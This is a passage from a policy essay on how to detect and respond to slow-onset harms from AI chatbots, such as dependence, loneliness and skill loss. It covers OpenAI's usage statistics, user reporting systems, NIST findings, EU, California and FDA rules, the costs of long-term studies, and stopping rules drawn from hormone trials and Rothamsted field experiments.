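OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

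A weekly share can't show how long heavy attachment to ChatGPT lasts. If the same 0.15% of users show signs of it every week, each of them has a lasting problem. If different users show signs each week, 7.8% do so over a year, but each may recover within days. The first case would be much more worrying as a sign of dependence, while the second would affect 52 times as many people. OpenAI could distinguish them by counting how many users flagged in one week are flagged again three months later.

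OpenAI's figures also lack a comparison group. As OpenAI notes, some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, with or without a chatbot. The figures show how often such people appear in its logs, which is useful for planning how ChatGPT should respond to them, but not whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

When the signs are this rare, small errors in detection can hide a slow trend. Suppose 700 users in a million have symptoms of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.10% of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. If the rate of false alarms rises to 0.12%, the detector flags about 200 more people, as if real cases had risen by nearly a third. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms and warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. To track a trend, a company would have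 to recalibrate each new detector, as with a new grader.

OpenAI has better evidence about the chatbot's behaviour. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65% to 80% across these areas, and clinicians preferred the new model's replies to GPT-4o's. However, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about what was desirable. Better replies may well help people, but the company did not measure their effect on users.

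In another post, on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. That work covers self-harm and harm to others, where an early warning might save a life within hours, but doesn't yet cover gradual dependence or loss of skill.

A company can learn more by asking users how they are doing as well as monitoring what they type. Working with MIT, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people in a four-week trial. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the company had never studied users' emotional attachment before, and one researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

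If OpenAI surveyed the same 4,000 people every six months and, with their consent, linked the answers to their usage, it could see whether changes in use come before changes in wellbeing. It would have to keep surveying people who stopped using ChatGPT, because its usage logs would no longer cover them. To show what ChatGPT had caused, OpenAI would also need to randomly assign differences in exposure, for example by using a holdout group.

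### Reports from users

Users can report problems that nobody expected and that a company would therefore not look for in its logs. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes public systems in which anyone can report a bad experience with a particular AI system, and analysts combine the reports over time.

The organisers have to decide what evidence should lead to action. They could insist on a statistical guarantee or accept something looser, such as a cluster of similar complaints. SCRIBE, one of the examples in the paper, takes the looser approach by grouping recent feedback from clinicians to find errors that might affect patients' safety. Organisers must also decide whether to stay in contact with the people who report. This would be especially valuable for slow-onset harms, because organisers could ask the same people a year later whether the problem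 had passed or grown.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) offers a test for organisers who want a guarantee. Analysts can update it with every new report to look for groups that suffer more than their share of harm. If people over 70 are 5% of an assistant's users, and people of all ages report harm at similar rates, those over 70 should send about 5% of the reports.

The test can be run as a series of bets, like those of the gambler described earlier, with an alarm if her $1 grows to $20. Here she bets that the true share is 10%. She doubles her money (10% ÷ 5%) when a report comes from someone over 70 and keeps 94.7% of it (90% ÷ 95%) when it comes from anyone else. If the share really is 10%, she will typically reach $20 after about 145 reports. An analyst who watches 100 groups at once should wait until the winnings for one group reach $2,000, which would take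 about 370 reports.

The paper tested its method on past mortgage decisions and reports of vaccine side effects. The method picked out groups already known to have fared worse, using only a fraction of the data.

This test works best when people know they have been harmed. People who lose a skill gradually may not notice, and those who do may blame their age or workload. The test also compares groups of users, so it would miss a harm that affected all of them equally. And if older people complain more readily than others, they can seem to suffer more harm than they do. Analysts would need a separate survey to find out how readily each group reports harm.

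Incident databases may also miss harms that don't make the news. Rao and colleagues found that each database uses its own criteria, and a participant in one of their workshops said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage." News outlets report a death after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, but not ten thousand people each seeing their friends a little less.

### Twenty thousand cases that look ordinary

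If an assistant has a million users, 10% of whom would be severely lonely without it, and it raises that share to 12%, it has harmed 20,000 people. But nothing distinguishes them from the 100,000 who would have been severely lonely anyway. Even a psychiatrist who interviewed all 120,000 might not be able to tell which cases the assistant had caused.

Counting reports wouldn't help much. If the assistant raised the number of severely lonely users from 100,000 to 120,000 and 1% of them complained, the company would receive 1,200 complaints instead of 1,000. It would receive the same 1,200 if the assistant were harmless and a television documentary had raised the share who complain from 1% to 1.2%.

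A comparison group makes the harm much easier to find. Complaints from a million users would leave a rise from 10% to 12% in doubt. If researchers could randomly assign people to use the assistant or not, and everyone kept to their assignment, about 3,900 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Drug safety has the same division of labour. In 1999, US health officials suspended use of an early rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of intussusception, a folding of the bowel that a later vaccine trial monitored closely. The condition is rare in healthy babies, so a few cases soon after vaccination were enough to raise suspicion.

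The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was harder to assess because it raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its older users would have had anyway. The convincing evidence came from randomised trials and from linked prescription and hospital records, including those of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. The records showed who took the drug, who took a similar one and who later fell ill.

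Reports about AI can probably help detect sudden breakdowns, as they helped detect the rotavirus vaccine's harm. For common problems such as loneliness or poor exam results, researchers would need something like the painkiller records, which doesn't exist for AI. The Korean study of myocarditis was possible because the authorities knew the date of every vaccination, but no hospital or school routinely records how much its patients or pupils use a chatbot. AI companies hold the data on chatbot use, while insurers, schools and employers hold the data on outcomes.

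### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues based their account of monitoring, written for NIST, on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The account sorts monitoring into six categories. Four cover whether a system works, stays available, resists attack and complies with the law. The other two concern people more directly. They are human factors, which covers how people and the system interact, and large-scale impacts, which includes whether the system promotes human flourishing.

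Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the published literature, and participants raised a wider range of problems in this category than in others. The NIST team takes this as a sign that researchers may have neglected the area. The comment count is weak evidence because it depends on who came and what they chose to discuss, but it is consistent with the shortage of long studies of AI users.

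NIST's list of unsolved problems includes how to capture feedback loops between people and AI, how to measure benefits to people, and how often to monitor. Participants also wanted to know how to monitor at all. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The document offers little guidance on how long to follow people because it is meant to collect problems, not prescribe methods.

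Two of the practical obstacles make slow-onset harm especially hard to study. First, employees often use AI through personal accounts, so an employer can't calculate their cumulative exposure or be sure that a comparison group isn't using AI. Second, the developer of a model often doesn't know how people use products other companies have built on it, while those companies may know little about the model. Neither the developer nor those companies can link a change in users to a change in the model unless they share records.

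NIST also heard that competition discourages careful oversight and that monitoring takes money, computing power and staff time. A company spends these resources now, while any benefit from detecting a slow-onset harm may come years later and go mostly to the company's users. For that reason alone, companies that monitor voluntarily will probably concentrate on problems that appear sooner.

### What the law requires

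Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An ordinary chatbot or AI companion is usually not classed as high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for these systems. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

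It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 72 itself. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, is consistent with this, since it describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But those sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is meant to check. The duty may therefore formally apply in December 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet.

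Even in its strongest form, Article 72 concerns the system's performance. Suppose a school uses AI to mark exams. If the marks stay accurate, the provider can show that the system still complies, even if teachers gradually lose the ability to mark without it.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. Cooley notes that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should continue monitoring them after release, for example through user feedback, channels for reporting problems and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.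 Public mental health is among its examples of other risks to consider. A developer could use a five-year study of its users to satisfy the code, but the code doesn't require one.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, deals more directly with effects on users. Since January 2026, operators have had to follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the law doesn't require them to find out what happened to anyone after a referral. The count will also be hard to interpret, because a rise from 1,000 referrals to 2,000 could mean more distress, more users or a better detector. Dividing by the number of users would account for growth in users but not for the other two explanations.

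US rules for medical devices come closest to requiring outcome data. Manufacturers, including those that make AI devices, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. The FDA can also order a study of certain devices after they go on sale, usually for up to three years, and the study can include a comparison group.

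But the rules are meant to detect harm from a device while someone is using it. If a doctor misses more adenomas on days when the detection software is off, the software hasn't malfunctioned, and the manufacturer would normally have nothing to report. Researchers found the possible loss of skill in Poland by going through the hospitals' own records. The FDA also lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes to AI software if they describe how they will test each change. Those tests measure the software's performance, so they wouldn't reveal a change in the doctors either.

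### What the new auditors will check

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from breaking into computer systems.

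None of the commitments Mascellino describes requires a company to study how its users fare over time. The reference to alignment during deployment might be broad enough for an auditor to ask about dependence or flattery. However, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and may have nothing to audit if the company has no control for gradual harm.

The timetable also suits risks that develop faster. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards in place. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies could still use the January standards to commit to a yearly survey of a random sample of users, which an auditor could check.

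| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Data on how people fare | Comparison group | Long follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Main high-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Not required | Not required | Of the system, not its users |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary; the legal duties behind it are in force | Optional | Not required | Of the model, not its users |
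| California SB 243 | In force; first reports due in July 2027 | Only counts of crisis referrals | Not required | Yearly totals, not individuals |
| US medical device rules | In force | Deaths and serious injuries | Only if the FDA orders a suitable study | Usually up to three years, if ordered |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment |

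### Should outside researchers have a right to the data?

Companies currently decide who studies their logs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing uncomfortable findings about Claude, but it chose the week, the definitions and the classifier, and two of the four researchers worked there. The researchers released their prompts and rating scales so that others could repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't find out whether people who use ChatGPT or Gemini have the same problems without access to those companies' conversations.

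A company that finds a slow-onset harm in its own product has commercial reasons to keep quiet or stop looking, and outsiders may not learn of the harm until years later. Supporters of a legal right to access company data can cite this conflict of interest. The EU has already accepted a version of this argument for social media. Its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Whether the law covers a chatbot in this way depends on how regulators classify it.

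The strongest objection to sharing logs is privacy, since removing names may not hide who wrote a conversation. Rao and colleagues also point out that companies may not be legally allowed to share logs that contain personal data without consent, and that they have often promised business customers they won't. A secure archive like the one described earlier would reduce the risk, but people who never agreed to take part could still reasonably object.

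A duty to share could also lead some companies to measure less, since they would have to disclose every worrying result. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring a few standard measurements from every large provider. But a measurement fixed in law may soon be out of date, and a company can learn to improve the number without improving its product.

For slow-onset harms, both sides of this debate may put too much weight on conversations. Researchers most need companies to provide a record of each person's exposure, including the dates and length of use, the model version and the features switched on. They could get outcomes from surveys, exams or health records. An exposure record reveals far less than the conversations, but it can still disclose private habits, such as being awake at four every morning.

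A modest law could therefore require large providers to send this record to an approved study when a user asks. Small numbers of volunteers already share their data, as some did in the deactivation experiment and for the simulated crisis conversations. A standard format would make it practical to recruit tens of thousands of them and follow them for years, including those who switch between companies' assistants.

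Volunteers would still differ from other users, and heavy users would still differ from light ones. Only the companies can easily assign features at random to millions of people, so outside researchers would also need to know about the long experiments that companies run. Regulators could require companies to register experiments in advance if they are planned to last more than, say, six months, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The register wouldn't have to reveal a secret feature until its release. If a company later published only the favourable results, anyone could see which experiments were missing. However, some companies might end their experiments after five months to avoid registering them.

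## When is a long study worth its cost?

Even with good access to company data, a long study of AI users would take a lot of money and participants' time. If 2,000 people spend an hour a month on tests and surveys for five years, they give up 120,000 hours, worth $2.4 million at $20 an hour. The comparison group may also miss something useful. If a company withheld a feature worth $10 a year per user from 200,000 users for two years, they would lose $4 million in value. If the product is harmful, everyone outside that group goes on using it until the study ends. By then the developer may have replaced it, since many models last only about a year.

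### What long studies have cost

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 to find the causes of heart disease. It started with 5,209 participants and a $500,000 allocation from the US government, according to NIH's *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025). Researchers linked smoking to heart disease after 11 years, high blood pressure and cholesterol to heart disease after 13, and high blood pressure to stroke after 22.

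By 2013 the Framingham Heart Study's main contract was worth about $9 million a year. Boston University's *Framingham Heart Study Carries on, Despite Budget Cuts* reports that the government then cut it by $4 million, and the study lost 19 staff and its regular medical examinations. The study's head feared losing participants too, because the examinations had kept them loyal for decades. Boston University later reported a new award of up to $38 million over seven years.

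The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme on older women's health, included a trial in which 16,608 women took either a combination of two hormones or a placebo. The trial stopped in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014) puts the trial's cost at $260 million in 2012 dollars. The paper estimates that, because of the result, 4.3 million fewer women took the combination over the next ten years, leading to 126,000 fewer breast cancers and 76,000 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease, but 263,000 more fractures. The estimated net return was $37.1 billion (95% interval $23.1 billion to $51.2 billion), or about $140 for every dollar spent. The institute that sponsored the trial also funded this analysis, but even the low end of the interval is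 nearly 90 times the trial's cost.

Some long studies, however, never produce a result. The US National Children's Study was meant to follow 100,000 children from the womb to the age of 21. The government allocated more than $1.3 billion to it, then cancelled it after nearly a decade of development because an expert panel judged it unfeasible (McCarthy, 2014, *US cancels plan to study 100 000 children from “womb” to age 21*).

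Even a successful study can lose its funding. In April 2025, US health officials planned to cut funding for the WHI's regional centres, then reversed the decision a day after NPR reported it, according to OPB's *HHS reverses course and restores funding for Women's Health Initiative* (2025). Lawes apparently considered ending the Rothamsted trials because of their cost once he knew how crops responded to the main nutrients. Johnston and Poulton (2018), in *The importance of long-term experiments in agriculture*, think he continued mainly because of a 20-year dispute with the German chemist Liebig over where plants get their nitrogen. If he had stopped, the Broadbalk trial would have ended long before the chalk ran out.

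### Putting a price on finding out sooner

The value of information is the expected benefit of making a better decision because of a study's findings. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users, and there is a 10% chance that it does each of them $50 worth of harm a year. A $20 million study would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it exists, and would reveal it four years before anyone would otherwise notice.

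1. If the harm is real, it costs users 10 million × $50 = $500 million a year.
2. Ending it four years sooner saves $2 billion.
3. The harm has a 10% chance of being real and the study an 80% chance of detecting it, so the expected saving is $2 billion × 0.10 × 0.80 = $160 million.
4. After paying for the study, the expected gain is $140 million.

The study would break even if the chance of harm were only 1.25%, so the researchers wouldn't need a precise estimate of that chance. But if the study cost as much as the Women's Health Initiative hormone trial, it would lose $100 million on average. Whether it is worth its cost also depends on what happens after harm is discovered.

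| Change to the example | Expected saving, before the cost of the study |
|---|---|
| None | $160 million |
| Users later make up half of what they lost | $80 million |
| The developer would have dropped the harmful feature after one more year anyway | $40 million |
| There is a 25% chance that anyone acts on the result | $40 million |
| Nobody would act on the result | Nothing |
| Each year of use causes a loss of $50 a year for ten years | $1.6 billion |
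| The harm is permanent and complete before the study ends | Nothing for existing users |

False alarms also reduce the study's value. Suppose the study has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding harm if the chatbot is harmless, and that this finding would lead the developer to withdraw the chatbot for a year, at a loss of $100 per user. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0.025 × $1 billion = $22.5 million, which lowers the net gain to about $118 million.

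Researchers can make these estimates before any harm has appeared. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Slow-onset harms are harder to price because insurers know roughly what it costs to replace a building, but nobody has a comparable figure for a lost friendship. Researchers could still test a range of values to see whether the decision to run a study depends on which one they use.

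### Can the damage be undone?

If people recover soon after they stop using a product, waiting for evidence harms them only during the wait. If they don't recover, each year of waiting adds to a loss that continues after the product is withdrawn. If the damage is permanent and happens early, a long study will finish too late to help the people who suffered it, so any protection has to be in place before the evidence arrives.

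Rothamsted's Highfield experiment measured damage and recovery on the same soil. The field had been grass since 1838. Researchers ploughed part of it for crops in 1949 and have kept another part bare since 1959. In 2008 they converted some of the grass to cropland or bare soil, and some of the cropland and bare soil back to grass.

Six years later, Jensen, Schjønning and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term changes in soil pore size distribution*, measured how much water the topsoil could hold for plants. Permanent grassland held 71 mm and permanent cropland 44 mm. Grassland converted to cropland had fallen to 60 mm, about 40% of the way to the permanent cropland figure. Cropland converted to grassland showed no recovery. On the bare soil, sowing grass reduced the space in the larger pores by 22%, because the ground settled once tractors stopped loosening it.

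Other properties recovered faster. In *Soil degradation and recovery* (2020), the same team reports that clumps of soil regained stability faster under grass than they lost it under cultivation. Poulton and colleagues add that changes in the soil's pores mostly took seven to ten years to show up in X-ray scans, so the six-year result is evidence of slow recovery rather than permanent damage.

Elsewhere at Rothamsted, some damage outlasted its cause. On a field called Agdell, clubroot, a disease of turnips and related crops, got worse as fertilised soil turned acidic. Staff corrected the acidity with lime, but the disease stayed in the ground and they could no longer grow root crops there. Lime also failed to restore the old yields at Woburn. Similarly, a company that fixes a harmful chatbot might not fully undo the harm to its users.

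The studies described earlier offer only hints about whether people recover. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the two-week break from AI assistants and the one-year follow-up of a five-week trial are mildly reassuring about short or moderate use. But none of them established that someone had lost a skill or a friend through AI and then tracked their recovery.

Different losses probably recover at different speeds. Attention may recover within days, but a neglected friendship may not recover at all. Researchers could measure attention, skill and social contact separately, testing former users two weeks, three months and a year after they stop using the system. A single overall score could hide a lasting loss if something else recovered quickly, as a single measure of soil health would have done at Highfield.

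### Wait, restrict or adapt?

Suppose an early study finds weak evidence that a chatbot gradually isolates its users. A regulator could wait for stronger evidence. A large body of research suggested that hormones protected women's health until the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) trial contradicted it. Weak evidence against a chatbot might be just as misleading, and acting on it could deprive people of a product that helps them.

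During the wait for strong evidence, people keep using a chatbot that may be harming them. If a buffer hides the damage, that evidence may not exist until the buffer is gone. Supporters of waiting can answer that nobody would learn whether the chatbot is harmful if nobody used it. That is a good answer if researchers are already running a suitable study, but not if nobody has planned one.

A regulator could instead restrict the chatbot now, for instance by limiting how long children can use it each day. This is most justified when the damage would be hard to undo and the people at risk can't easily judge the danger themselves. But the limit might take away a real benefit to guard against a harm that doesn't exist, and restrictions can be hard to remove.

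Hormone treatment shows how long it can take to work out whom a warning should cover. Most women in the WHI trial started treatment long after menopause, and later analyses suggest that the risks may differ for younger women, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*. Regulators were still revising warnings in October 2026, when the FDA removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the most prominent warning on three hormone patches. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the label, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

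Supporters of early restriction can partly answer this objection by giving each restriction an end date. They could also lift it first for a randomly chosen half of the families who want it lifted. Comparing the two halves would then provide some of the evidence needed to decide whether to keep the restriction.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to what AI does. They expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adjust. They accept that slowing AI down can buy valuable time, but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

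Resilience to slow-onset harms could mean that hospitals regularly practise without AI and companies keep enough engineers who can repair faults unaided. These measures are useful even if nobody knows which harm is coming.

But people can't adapt to a loss they haven't noticed, and organisations may adopt AI faster than they learn to cope with it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is already outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is a reason to invest more in resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. That reply is less reassuring if, as they also argue, organisations are slow to change, because they will then be slow to protect themselves too.

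These approaches can work together. Practising without AI requires few enough resources that most workplaces could start now. Early limits make sense where damage would be lasting and the users are children or otherwise vulnerable. Waiting is reasonable for useful products whose effects are probably reversible, as long as a study is under way with a set date for results.

### Deciding what to do before the results arrive

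A company that decides how to respond only after seeing a bad result will have a strong incentive to explain the result away. A binding commitment made in advance could therefore be worth more than a better study. In the chatbot example, raising the chance that someone acts from 25% to 80% would increase the expected saving from $40 million to $128 million. Raising the study's power from 80% to 95% instead would increase it to only $47.5 million.

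The WHI hormone trials show how to make such rules. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women’s Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, explain that an independent board reviewed the data every six months. Before the rules were settled, statisticians showed board members hypothetical results and asked whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be undecided. Their answers showed which outcomes mattered most to them while they could still discuss those outcomes calmly.

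The board then set a looser statistical threshold for harm (10%) than for benefit (5%), because the volunteers were healthy and deserved more protection from risk. It would consider stopping the study for harm if the result for one of the listed diseases crossed its limit and a combined index of serious illnesses and deaths also indicated harm.

The researchers expected the hormones to take years to have their full effect, so their plan gave early differences less weight. A heart attack six months after a woman joined counted only one-sixth as much as one after three years. When another trial reported extra heart disease in the first year of treatment, the board also asked for unweighted figures, which revealed early harm better. A study of slow-onset harm could easily repeat this mistake if its designers are too sure that harm won't appear early.

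By early 2000 the unweighted figures suggested that women taking the combination had more heart disease and strokes, but neither result had crossed its limit. The board still recommended telling participants about the risk, and repeated the recommendation in 2001. In spring 2002 the breast cancer result reached 3.19 standard errors in the direction of harm, past the limit of 2.32. The combined index also pointed to harm, and the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early.

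An AI study could set similar rules. The table shows example rules for a five-year trial of an AI tutor, with unaided exam scores as the main outcome. Researchers would need to adjust the thresholds for repeated looks at the data.

| Result | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the tutor score at least 0.05 SD lower, significant at the 10% level | Warn schools, parents and students | Independent board |
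| They score at least 0.10 SD lower, significant at the 5% level | Redesign the tutor, for example to give hints instead of answers | The board requires a change; the developer chooses it |
| They still score at least 0.10 SD lower a year after the redesign | Withdraw the tutor | Education authority, under its contract with the developer |
| After five years, the 95% interval excludes a loss of 0.05 SD or more | End the trial and publish the result | Independent board |

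The developer should not decide whether a threshold has been reached, because a warning or withdrawal would lose it money. Parents and teachers should help set the thresholds, since statisticians can't determine how large a loss in exam scores is acceptable. A sudden, severe harm such as a suicide would need an immediate review, whatever the exam scores show.

A study should also end if it can no longer answer its question, for instance because most participants have left or the comparison group has started using the same AI. Flat early results alone are not a good reason to stop. Johnston and Poulton recommend ending a field trial if its managers can't change it to keep it relevant.

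Sometimes the researchers can change the question instead. Rothamsted's staff stopped giving phosphorus to a field now called the Exhaustion Land in 1901, and for more than 80 years they measured how the soil's reserves declined. In 1986 they decided that continuing would teach them little more, so they began adding phosphorus to part of the field to see how quickly it would recover. Within three years, some plots had enough phosphorus that adding more no longer raised the barley yield. Researchers who had shown that an AI product harms its users could likewise end the exposure and spend the remaining money studying how well those people recover.
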